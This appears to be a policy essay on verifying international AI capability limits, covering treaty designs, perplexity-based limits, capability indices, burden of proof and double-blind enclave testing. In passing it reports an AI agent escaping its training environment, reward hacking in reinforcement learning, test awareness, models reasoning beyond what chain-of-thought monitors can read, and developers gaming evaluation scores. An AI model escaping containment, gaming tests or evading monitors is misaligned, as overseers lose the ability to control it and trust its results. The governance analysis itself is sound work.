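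Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and risk management, but a public body would have to test the model itself, both during and after training, with access that might extend to the weights. This body would usually belong to the developer's own government, because an institute may get such deep access only to models built in its own country. National institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results. The American and British institutes had already tested models together. China had no official institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

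Home testing keeps the weights in the country, so a state reveals few secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it easily meets the security requirement but probably fails the transparency requirement, because a government that wanted to hide a dangerous model would control the people testing it. The treaty would also track chip sales and allow inspections of data centres, possibly by an international body. Inspectors might discover an undeclared training run that way, but they could not tell whether an institute had passed a model it should have failed.

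### What would trigger a pause

Under the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, governments must make sure development pauses.

The treaty gives no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". The 2024 article suggested a 0.002% chance of losing control per year, which it described as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a US goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which is five times looser.

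Tests could not establish either figure for an AI model. To show with 95% confidence, from observation alone, that the risk is below 0.002% a year, testers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, combined across all copies of the model. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI might escape control.

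A pause would therefore depend on judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of what evidence should count. Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to provide positive evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries, although they concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

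The treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position. Institutes may demand a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set level. This is the better choice if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, because a government that waits for convincing proof of danger may get it too late. But it also gives an institute wide discretion to stop a model it merely dislikes, and a rival state will suspect the institute of doing so.

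### When the institutes disagree

Scholefield and colleagues give no procedure for disagreements between institutes. Their summary gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions make each state responsible for enforcing a pause.

If the American institute passes an American model and the Chinese institute considers it dangerous, no existing rule decides the outcome. If any institute could order a pause, China and the United States could halt each other's models. If a majority decided, China would usually lose, since most of the governments with institutes in early 2025 were American allies. If the home institute decided, the treaty would add little to national regulation. When the Existential Risk Observatory announced the paper in March 2025, it listed mass unemployment, extreme inequality and defences against hostile AI as possible topics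 for further work, but not how to settle such disputes.

The treaty would "ideally" cover military models, so the Canadian ministry might have to submit its version. That depends first on how the institutes count compute, because experts disagree about whether to include training done after the main run. If only the new training counts, the ministry's 10²³ FLOP would fall below a threshold of 10²⁴. If all the training counts, Canada's institute would have to test a secret system from another part of its government, and perhaps order the ministry to stop. Other countries would have to rely on what Canada told them.

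The company's earlier pass would be a poor guide to the ministry's version. The testers judged the risk acceptable partly because the model refused to help attackers, and the ministry has removed those refusals. A test against a capability limit would be a better guide if the testers had also removed the refusals before running it.

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would keep foreign inspectors even further from the models. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify that a country has adequate AI laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator would license AI companies, large data centres and training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The company or an outside tester would examine each model under the regulator's supervision, and the international body would not need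 to see it. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

Civil aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if its government does not meet the agency's standards. For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.

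Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write these restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Penalties would then follow automatically, so governments would not need the political will to punish each offender. But they admit that the arrangement might collapse if a few large markets left. It would therefore constrain the United States and China least. Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation, because customs officers can't easily tell which AI system helped to design an imported product.

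The authors describe national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. This firewall protects the models better than the knowledge needed to write the standards. To set a sensible compute threshold, the international body has to know how efficient the best algorithms are, and a company that had found a tenfold improvement would not want its rivals to hear of it. A government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, but other governments would then have less reason to agree.

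A certificate is also weak evidence about any particular model, because a competent regulator can still miss something. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. That is an excellent record for aviation, but a single failure might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

The Canadian case would cause no trouble under this plan. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The company's model is civilian and the ministry's version presumably is not. The ministry's 100 chips also fall well below the 1,000 at which they suggest licensing a data centre. Canada's regulator might have to approve the transfer of the weights, but Canada alone would decide that, and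 it would keep its certificate.

### Belfield's division of work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows more from nuclear inspection. National authorities would assess large training runs before they begin, check the developer's security, test the model and decide whether to allow its release. An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that companies and governments follow them.

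The agency would first compare what companies promised with what national testers found. Later it could monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing. Eventually it might send inspectors to the largest data centres, where they could open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. They would not need the model weights for this. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips under a companion agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

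Belfield deals with the danger of espionage mainly by leaving out China, the most likely spy. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls and the fear of Chinese spying. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to create, but the agency then couldn't reassure either the United States or China about the other, as a ban on superintelligence requires.

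Belfield seems to expect military use of AI, but does not specify whether inspectors could examine it. He quotes the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which the agency's help must not further any military purpose. His version for AI replaces that condition with a duty to prevent "unsafe or insecure" development. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced models together, and compares this to their joint programme for the F-35 fighter, in which the United States gets the greatest defence benefit.

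The agency would probably miss the Canadian ministry's work. The extra training uses a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield treats as the usual threshold for scrutiny, and the inspectors would visit only the largest clusters.

The outcome might be different if the allied project had trained the model. The project could then send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies, and the international agency would watch for copying and for further training that added dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this to monitoring a power station that receives enriched uranium. Trager and colleagues would leave checks on further training to national regulators, whereas Belfield gives them to an international body. However, the defence ministry would be unwilling to admit inspectors, because they would be looking for the very ability it wants.

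Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. Others have since developed the nuclear comparison. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use on AI. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall 2026) urged governments to use United Nations meetings in Geneva that July to start building a global agency. The policy researcher Miles Brundage is more doubtful. He argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, even with access to data centres.

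### Why leave military AI out

Trager and colleagues do not exclude military AI because they think it is safe. They write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that governments should work on regulating military AI at the same time, through a separate process. They give three reasons for putting civilian AI first:

- Private companies lead the field. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government.
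- Governments were already drafting rules for civilian AI, which they could extend into an international system.
- Arms control is slow and often fails, so a single agreement covering both could hold up the part that governments can achieve soon.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception for military and national-security systems.

A partial agreement could also help prepare for a fuller one. Regulators would learn to monitor civilian AI systems and could later apply the same techniques to military ones. Armed forces depend heavily on civilian technology, so civilian safety rules would influence military systems even without a treaty. The IAEA developed this way. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 states now belong to it. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, also favour starting small, with bilateral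 oversight of laboratories by governments while work towards a multilateral body continues.

The nuclear example is less encouraging about speed. States settled the IAEA's model inspection agreement thirteen years after the agency was founded, whereas by Belfield's figures the compute used to train OpenAI's leading models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2022. Trust built through commercial testing also may not extend to military AI, because a company can gain customers by letting testers in, while a defence ministry that does so mostly gives its rivals information.

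The main objection to excluding military AI is that doing so may exempt the most dangerous systems. Trager and colleagues make much of this argument themselves, noting that military competition can be far more severe than competition between firms and that states may take great risks for new capabilities. Their example is the first nuclear test, which went ahead although scientists on the project believed it had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere.

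Exempting military AI would also let a state exceed a capability limit by moving its leading laboratory into the defence ministry, with the same staff, chips and models. Its rival would see the laboratory leave the inspection system and would have to assume it was exceeding the limit.

Private companies' lead in AI is a weaker reason to exclude military AI from inspection than it seems. If companies build the strongest models, ministries will often start with those models, as in the Canadian case, and most of the capability will exist before anyone labels it military. This suggests a narrower exemption that lets a ministry keep only its adaptation and its classified data secret. Testers could examine every large model before a ministry adapted it, including any the ministry trained itself, and use further training to look for abilities that the ministry might bring out.

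Such a test could still miss abilities that come from the classified data. It would require a ministry to declare its own large training runs, which some governments would refuse. But it would stop a state from openly using the exemption to build a superintelligence from scratch. The broader exclusion is a reasonable concession to get rules against careless releases and criminal misuse by civilians, but it is a poor basis for a ban on superintelligence, because an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an army built it.

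## OpenAI's proposed capability limit and the problem of measuring it

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the 2023 certification plan and Belfield's agency all need testers who can tell when a model has become too capable, but none of the three proposals includes a scale for measuring capability. OpenAI suggested one in November 2026.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more able. Before passing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent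 got out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and that OpenAI lost ground to competitors as a result.

In 2023 the same two men had called for an international authority with the power to inspect. This time, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a laboratory without adequate safeguards would have to stop. But companies that set their own limits can also agree to relax them, and a defence ministry that trained its own model would not be a party to the agreement.

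The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of text. If so, better prediction should indicate greater general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test for.

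Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

### Calculating perplexity

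A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a tester takes a text that the model has not trained on and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

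log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose the text is "The inspectors arrive on Tuesday", and the tester gives the model the first word. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| inspectors | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| arrive | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 1.61 |
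| Average | | 2.13 |

The log-perplexity is 2.13 and the perplexity is 8.4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. This means perplexity fell from 2.7 to less than 2.3.

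Inspectors would need fairly deep access to make this measurement. OpenAI scores the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that makes it a useful assistant. Inspectors would therefore need a version that the company may never have released, along with the probabilities behind its predictions, but not a copy of the weights. The result is also commercially sensitive, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.

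Perplexity is an average, so it can also hide what matters most. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that any confident model will have some inputs that it probably gets wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. A dangerous ability might similarly depend on getting right a few difficult steps that would make up a tiny part of any general test text.

### Comparing two laboratories

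Companies split text into tokens in different ways. A second laboratory's model might assign the sentence about the inspectors the same probability as the first laboratory's model does, but split two of the words in half.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | inspectors, arrive, on, Tuesday | inspect, ors, arrive, on, Tues, day |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
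| Log-perplexity per token | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Perplexity per token | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Log-perplexity per character | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Laboratory B seems to have halved its perplexity only because it divided the same total by six instead of four. Its model predicts the text no better. Dividing by the number of characters removes the difference.

Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this problem affects the two leading companies. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the line. OpenAI researchers quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that they had not proposed a specific rule. OpenAI's own chart may have the same flaw. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the company changed how it splits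 text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training, and it admits the sample was small. Anthropic could not repeat the measurement without reading OpenAI's private code. An inspectorate would need a text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret so nobody could prepare for it.

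States would also argue about what the text should contain. A Chinese model would probably look less capable on English legal writing than on Chinese text, and a model built for programming would look more capable on code than on either. Because a poor score keeps a model under the limit, each government would have a reason to propose texts that its own models predict badly.

### Where the first limit might fall

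Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not propose a number for the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.7 in two and a half months, by early February 2027, and to 0.68 in four months, by late March. At the older rate, reaching 0.7 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years.

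The newer rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, progress should slow once the company has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this.

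A limit at 0.7 would fit the proposal's main principle poorly. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but log-perplexity does not compare models with people. It also doesn't show which abilities a model has. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale, and Pachocki writes that he does not know what will appear at 0.7. The limit would be a point at which to pause and examine a model, chosen because something important might happen there.

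### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and shared Anthropic's own. He agrees with the larger aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to using it as a limit.

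The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the post. The index combines many tests into a single score, and a higher score means a more capable model. The two companies' losses cannot be compared.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
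| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show a smaller reversal of the same kind. Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than the internal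 model from August but also scores higher on the index.

A loss limit would also be easy to evade. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that ordinary training choices can raise a base model's loss without weakening the finished product, and that this costs almost nothing because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a broad index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, because he thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though still easy enough for a developer that deliberately sabotages its score on a known text.

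Kaplan is probably right about an international agreement, even if the danger is modest among companies that broadly trust each other. A state that secretly wanted a stronger model could defend each training choice as sound engineering, and inspectors would have to prove it had a different motive.

If the limit kept companies from improving the base model, they might also use smaller ones and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to pursue points at the expense of what its developers wanted. Kaplan published the results of automated audits of four recent Claude models as evidence that stronger base models are safer. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour, and the results were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5,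 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. It covers four models from one company, and the best-behaved model also showed the most awareness of being tested. OpenAI has a reason to worry about strong base models too. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan replies that the monitors will improve along with the models, but neither company has shown which danger is greater.

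Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to employees' and could test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period between finishing a powerful model and using it for AI research. These measures would cover internal models, which matters because Anthropic's strongest internal model is almost seven points ahead of any model it sells.

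A capability limit would not stop the research that makes the next model better. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman warned that companies would keep finding better algorithms while staying below the limit. If a rival then stole that research, or the limit was lifted, capabilities could jump suddenly. He would rather cap compute, as the MIRI draft does.

But a compute cap has to be low to work. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that were the most capable available. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure.

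### Indices and time horizons

A composite index tests the finished model, so it captures the gains from reinforcement learning. The best-known public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them, and a common form of it is:

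expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s*(*C* − *D*) is 3, it should score 95%, and after that a large improvement in capability adds little to the score. A single benchmark therefore distinguishes models only over a narrow range of capability. The researchers fitted about 40 benchmarks and 200 models together, which let them place models on one scale even if the models had never taken the same test.

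An index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train for particular tests, and few tests resemble messy real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that recent gains may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. And because an index averages scores, a model with a moderate overall score might still be excellent at attacking computer networks, the ability that the Canadian defence ministry in the earlier example wanted.

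A limit set on Anthropic's version of the index would be hard for anyone else to enforce. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If a treaty set a limit of 190 on that scale, inspectors would need Anthropic's private tests, and every other developer would have to trust that the tests were fair.

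METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR has skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

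This comes closer to what Altman and Brockman want, since it compares models with people. But a model with a 24-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon does not show that it can replace a person for 24 hours. Its horizon at 80% success would be much shorter. Work inside a company is also less tidy than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

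Long tasks are also scarce. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. When the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* described that as close to the most METR could measure, because longer tasks are expensive to build and check. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

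### The same model under two setups

The prompts and tools in a test setup can change a model's score enough to reverse a verdict. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

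If a treaty prohibited any model that scored above 90%, Astra would breach it on the adapted setup and comply on the standard one. Its developer could argue that only the standard setup tests all models the same way. An inspector could reply that the treaty limits what a model can do, and that the adapted result shows Astra can solve the whole test.

The inspector has the better argument, because finding the most a model can do is different from making a fair comparison. But inspectors would have to find the adapted setup themselves, because a company facing a limit has no reason to help them. A model may also score below its real ability, so a low score cannot prove compliance.

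Even careful comparisons between companies can depend on how the models are set up. In Anthropic's index, its own models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's ran in the public one. This difference might partly explain why Astra scored three points below Fable 5.2.

### Who has to prove it

METR reportedly estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the range of values that fit the test results reasonably well. Suppose a treaty bans models with a horizon above 24 hours.

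The two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model passes, because the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The model's horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the limit is 24 hours. If the inspector has to prove a breach, the model passes because its horizon may be below the limit. If the developer has to prove compliance, the model fails because its horizon may be above the limit.

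This would happen often. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. If other results were equally uncertain, and each estimate were in the middle of its interval on a logarithmic scale, an inspector could prove a breach only when the estimate was above 61 hours, and a developer could prove compliance only when it was below 9.4 hours. Between those figures, the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would take almost ten months to pass through that range.

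Setting the burden of proof involves a trade-off between false alarms, in which a compliant model fails, and missed breaches, in which a prohibited model passes. The next table applies the same uncertainty to 100 hypothetical models. Ninety comply, with a true horizon of 12 hours, and ten exceed the limit, with a true horizon of 48 hours.

| Rule | Breaches caught, out of 10 | Breaches missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
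|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector must prove a breach | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The best estimate decides | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| The developer must prove compliance | 10 | 0 | 62 |

Under the middle rule, 7 of the 16 accusations are false. Compliant models are much more common than violating ones, so even a small error rate among compliant models produces many false accusations. A state would not accept those odds if an accusation could lead to sanctions or, as in the MIRI draft, a military strike.

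More testing would reduce the uncertainty only slowly, because halving it takes roughly four times as many tasks, and each 24-hour task occupies a skilled person for three working days. By the time inspectors had built and checked enough tasks, the developer might have a new model.

People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic will want the burden on the developer, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Westover and Sheffield (2026) make a similar choice in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which defines the uses of computing power that a slowdown should restrict. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI. The European Union's AI Act also puts some of the burden on developers by presuming that a model above a compute threshold has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

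Altman and Brockman would require a laboratory that wants to pass a threshold to demonstrate its safeguards, but they do not say who must prove that a model has reached the threshold. A laboratory could avoid demonstrating its safeguards by disputing the measurement.

A treaty could set different burdens of proof for different consequences. A developer that could not show its model was below the limit might have to pause and allow more tests, but the inspector would have to prove a breach before formally finding one. In the 24-hour example, Mythos Preview would be paused, but its developer would not be found in breach. This seems fairer than a single rule. It would still temporarily stop most of the compliant models in the table, and a government that believed its rival was racing ahead might not wait for more tests.

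The evidence behind a finding may also be too secret to argue about openly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors, whom Anthropic had invited, could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A state contesting a finding by foreign inspectors would have to either show its rivals the evidence or ask them to accept its word.

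## Testing a model without seeing its weights

When outsiders test a model, the owner wants to hide the weights and the tester wants to hide the questions. An owner who sees the questions in advance can train the model to answer them or, under a capability limit, to fail them. The questions may also be sensitive. To test whether a model can break into military networks, inspectors might need to use a software flaw that their own government has kept secret.

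In most tests, either the tester or the company risks exposing its secrets. The company can read any questions sent through its normal service, and the tester can copy the weights if the company hands them over. Contracts can forbid both, but questions also get into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do especially little to protect the tester.

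*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that two outside organizations tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute wrote its own questions. The test ran in a secure enclave, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

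### How the enclave keeps both secrets

The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to derive a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. The manufacturer vouches for the public key in a published certificate. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. If the cloud company that owns the machine took out the memory, it would find only scrambled data.

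Attestation then shows each side what software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each side compares them with the ones it expects. Each side also sends a fresh random number that the signed list must include, so nobody can reuse an old list. The signed list comes with a new encryption key, and data encrypted with that key can be opened only inside that enclave.

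A hash shows that the software has not changed, but not what it does. The design therefore requires reproducible software, meaning published source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can rebuild it and check the hash, and one honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layer is the chip maker's own code, which is closed and cannot be checked this way, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

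Once both sides are satisfied, they upload the model, the questions and the code that connects them. The code runs only if both sides approve it. To help write it, each side can first give the other a fake model or fake questions in the same format as the real ones. The code may also contain trade secrets, so its owner can black out parts of it. Software checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that cannot send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen, and shuts down. The only extra power held by the side that set up the machine is the ability to switch it off.

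Trask and colleagues compare this kind of testing to a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Similarly, an enclave could report only whether a model is above a capability limit. That would help protect detailed test results, which are themselves secret. A model that fills the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 contains 640 billion bits, while a yes-or-no answer contains only one.

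A tester could still learn more by repeating the test with different limits. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a score on a 100-point scale to within a point. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix the limit in advance and ration the tests.

### What the Gemini pilot tested

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's questions were about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The test ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

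Trask and colleagues say that the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the pilot. They report no scores, so their paper shows that organisations with real secrets could complete such a test, but not how safe or capable Gemini is.

In the diagram of the method, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but in AVERI's test the individual answers came out too. AVERI decrypted them and its staff judged them, while Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. This is a sensible way to judge harmful content, but a state would be more reluctant to release answers than scores, because thousands of answers reveal much more about a model than one score does. The answers would also be more dangerous in a capability test, since testers would want the model's safeguards removed.

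The pilot also fell short of the full design in three ways:

- Google would have had to do too much engineering to run Gemini on open-source parts alone, so AVERI could not inspect or check all the code.
- Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this test, the cloud provider also owned the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a test of a small commercial model. A government testing a rival's model would have less reason to accept it.

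### The 2024 trial

The UK's AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenMined ran an earlier trial of the same approach in 2024, with no secrets at stake. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it went.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which anyone could download | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows from a public set of biology questions | Unreleased questions from MLCommons and Singapore |
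| Machine | One H100 with an AMD processor, in Microsoft's cloud | One H100 with an Intel processor, in Google's cloud |
| The model's design | Fully visible to the researcher | Partly hidden |
| Who checked the attestation | Nvidia and Microsoft | Google, with Nvidia's software for the H100 |

The main advance in the 2026 test was that both sides had secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the milestone that the first trial, in 2024, had missed. But the secrecy also made the test harder to check, because the two sides could no longer read all the code that ran on the model and the questions, as they could when none of it was secret.

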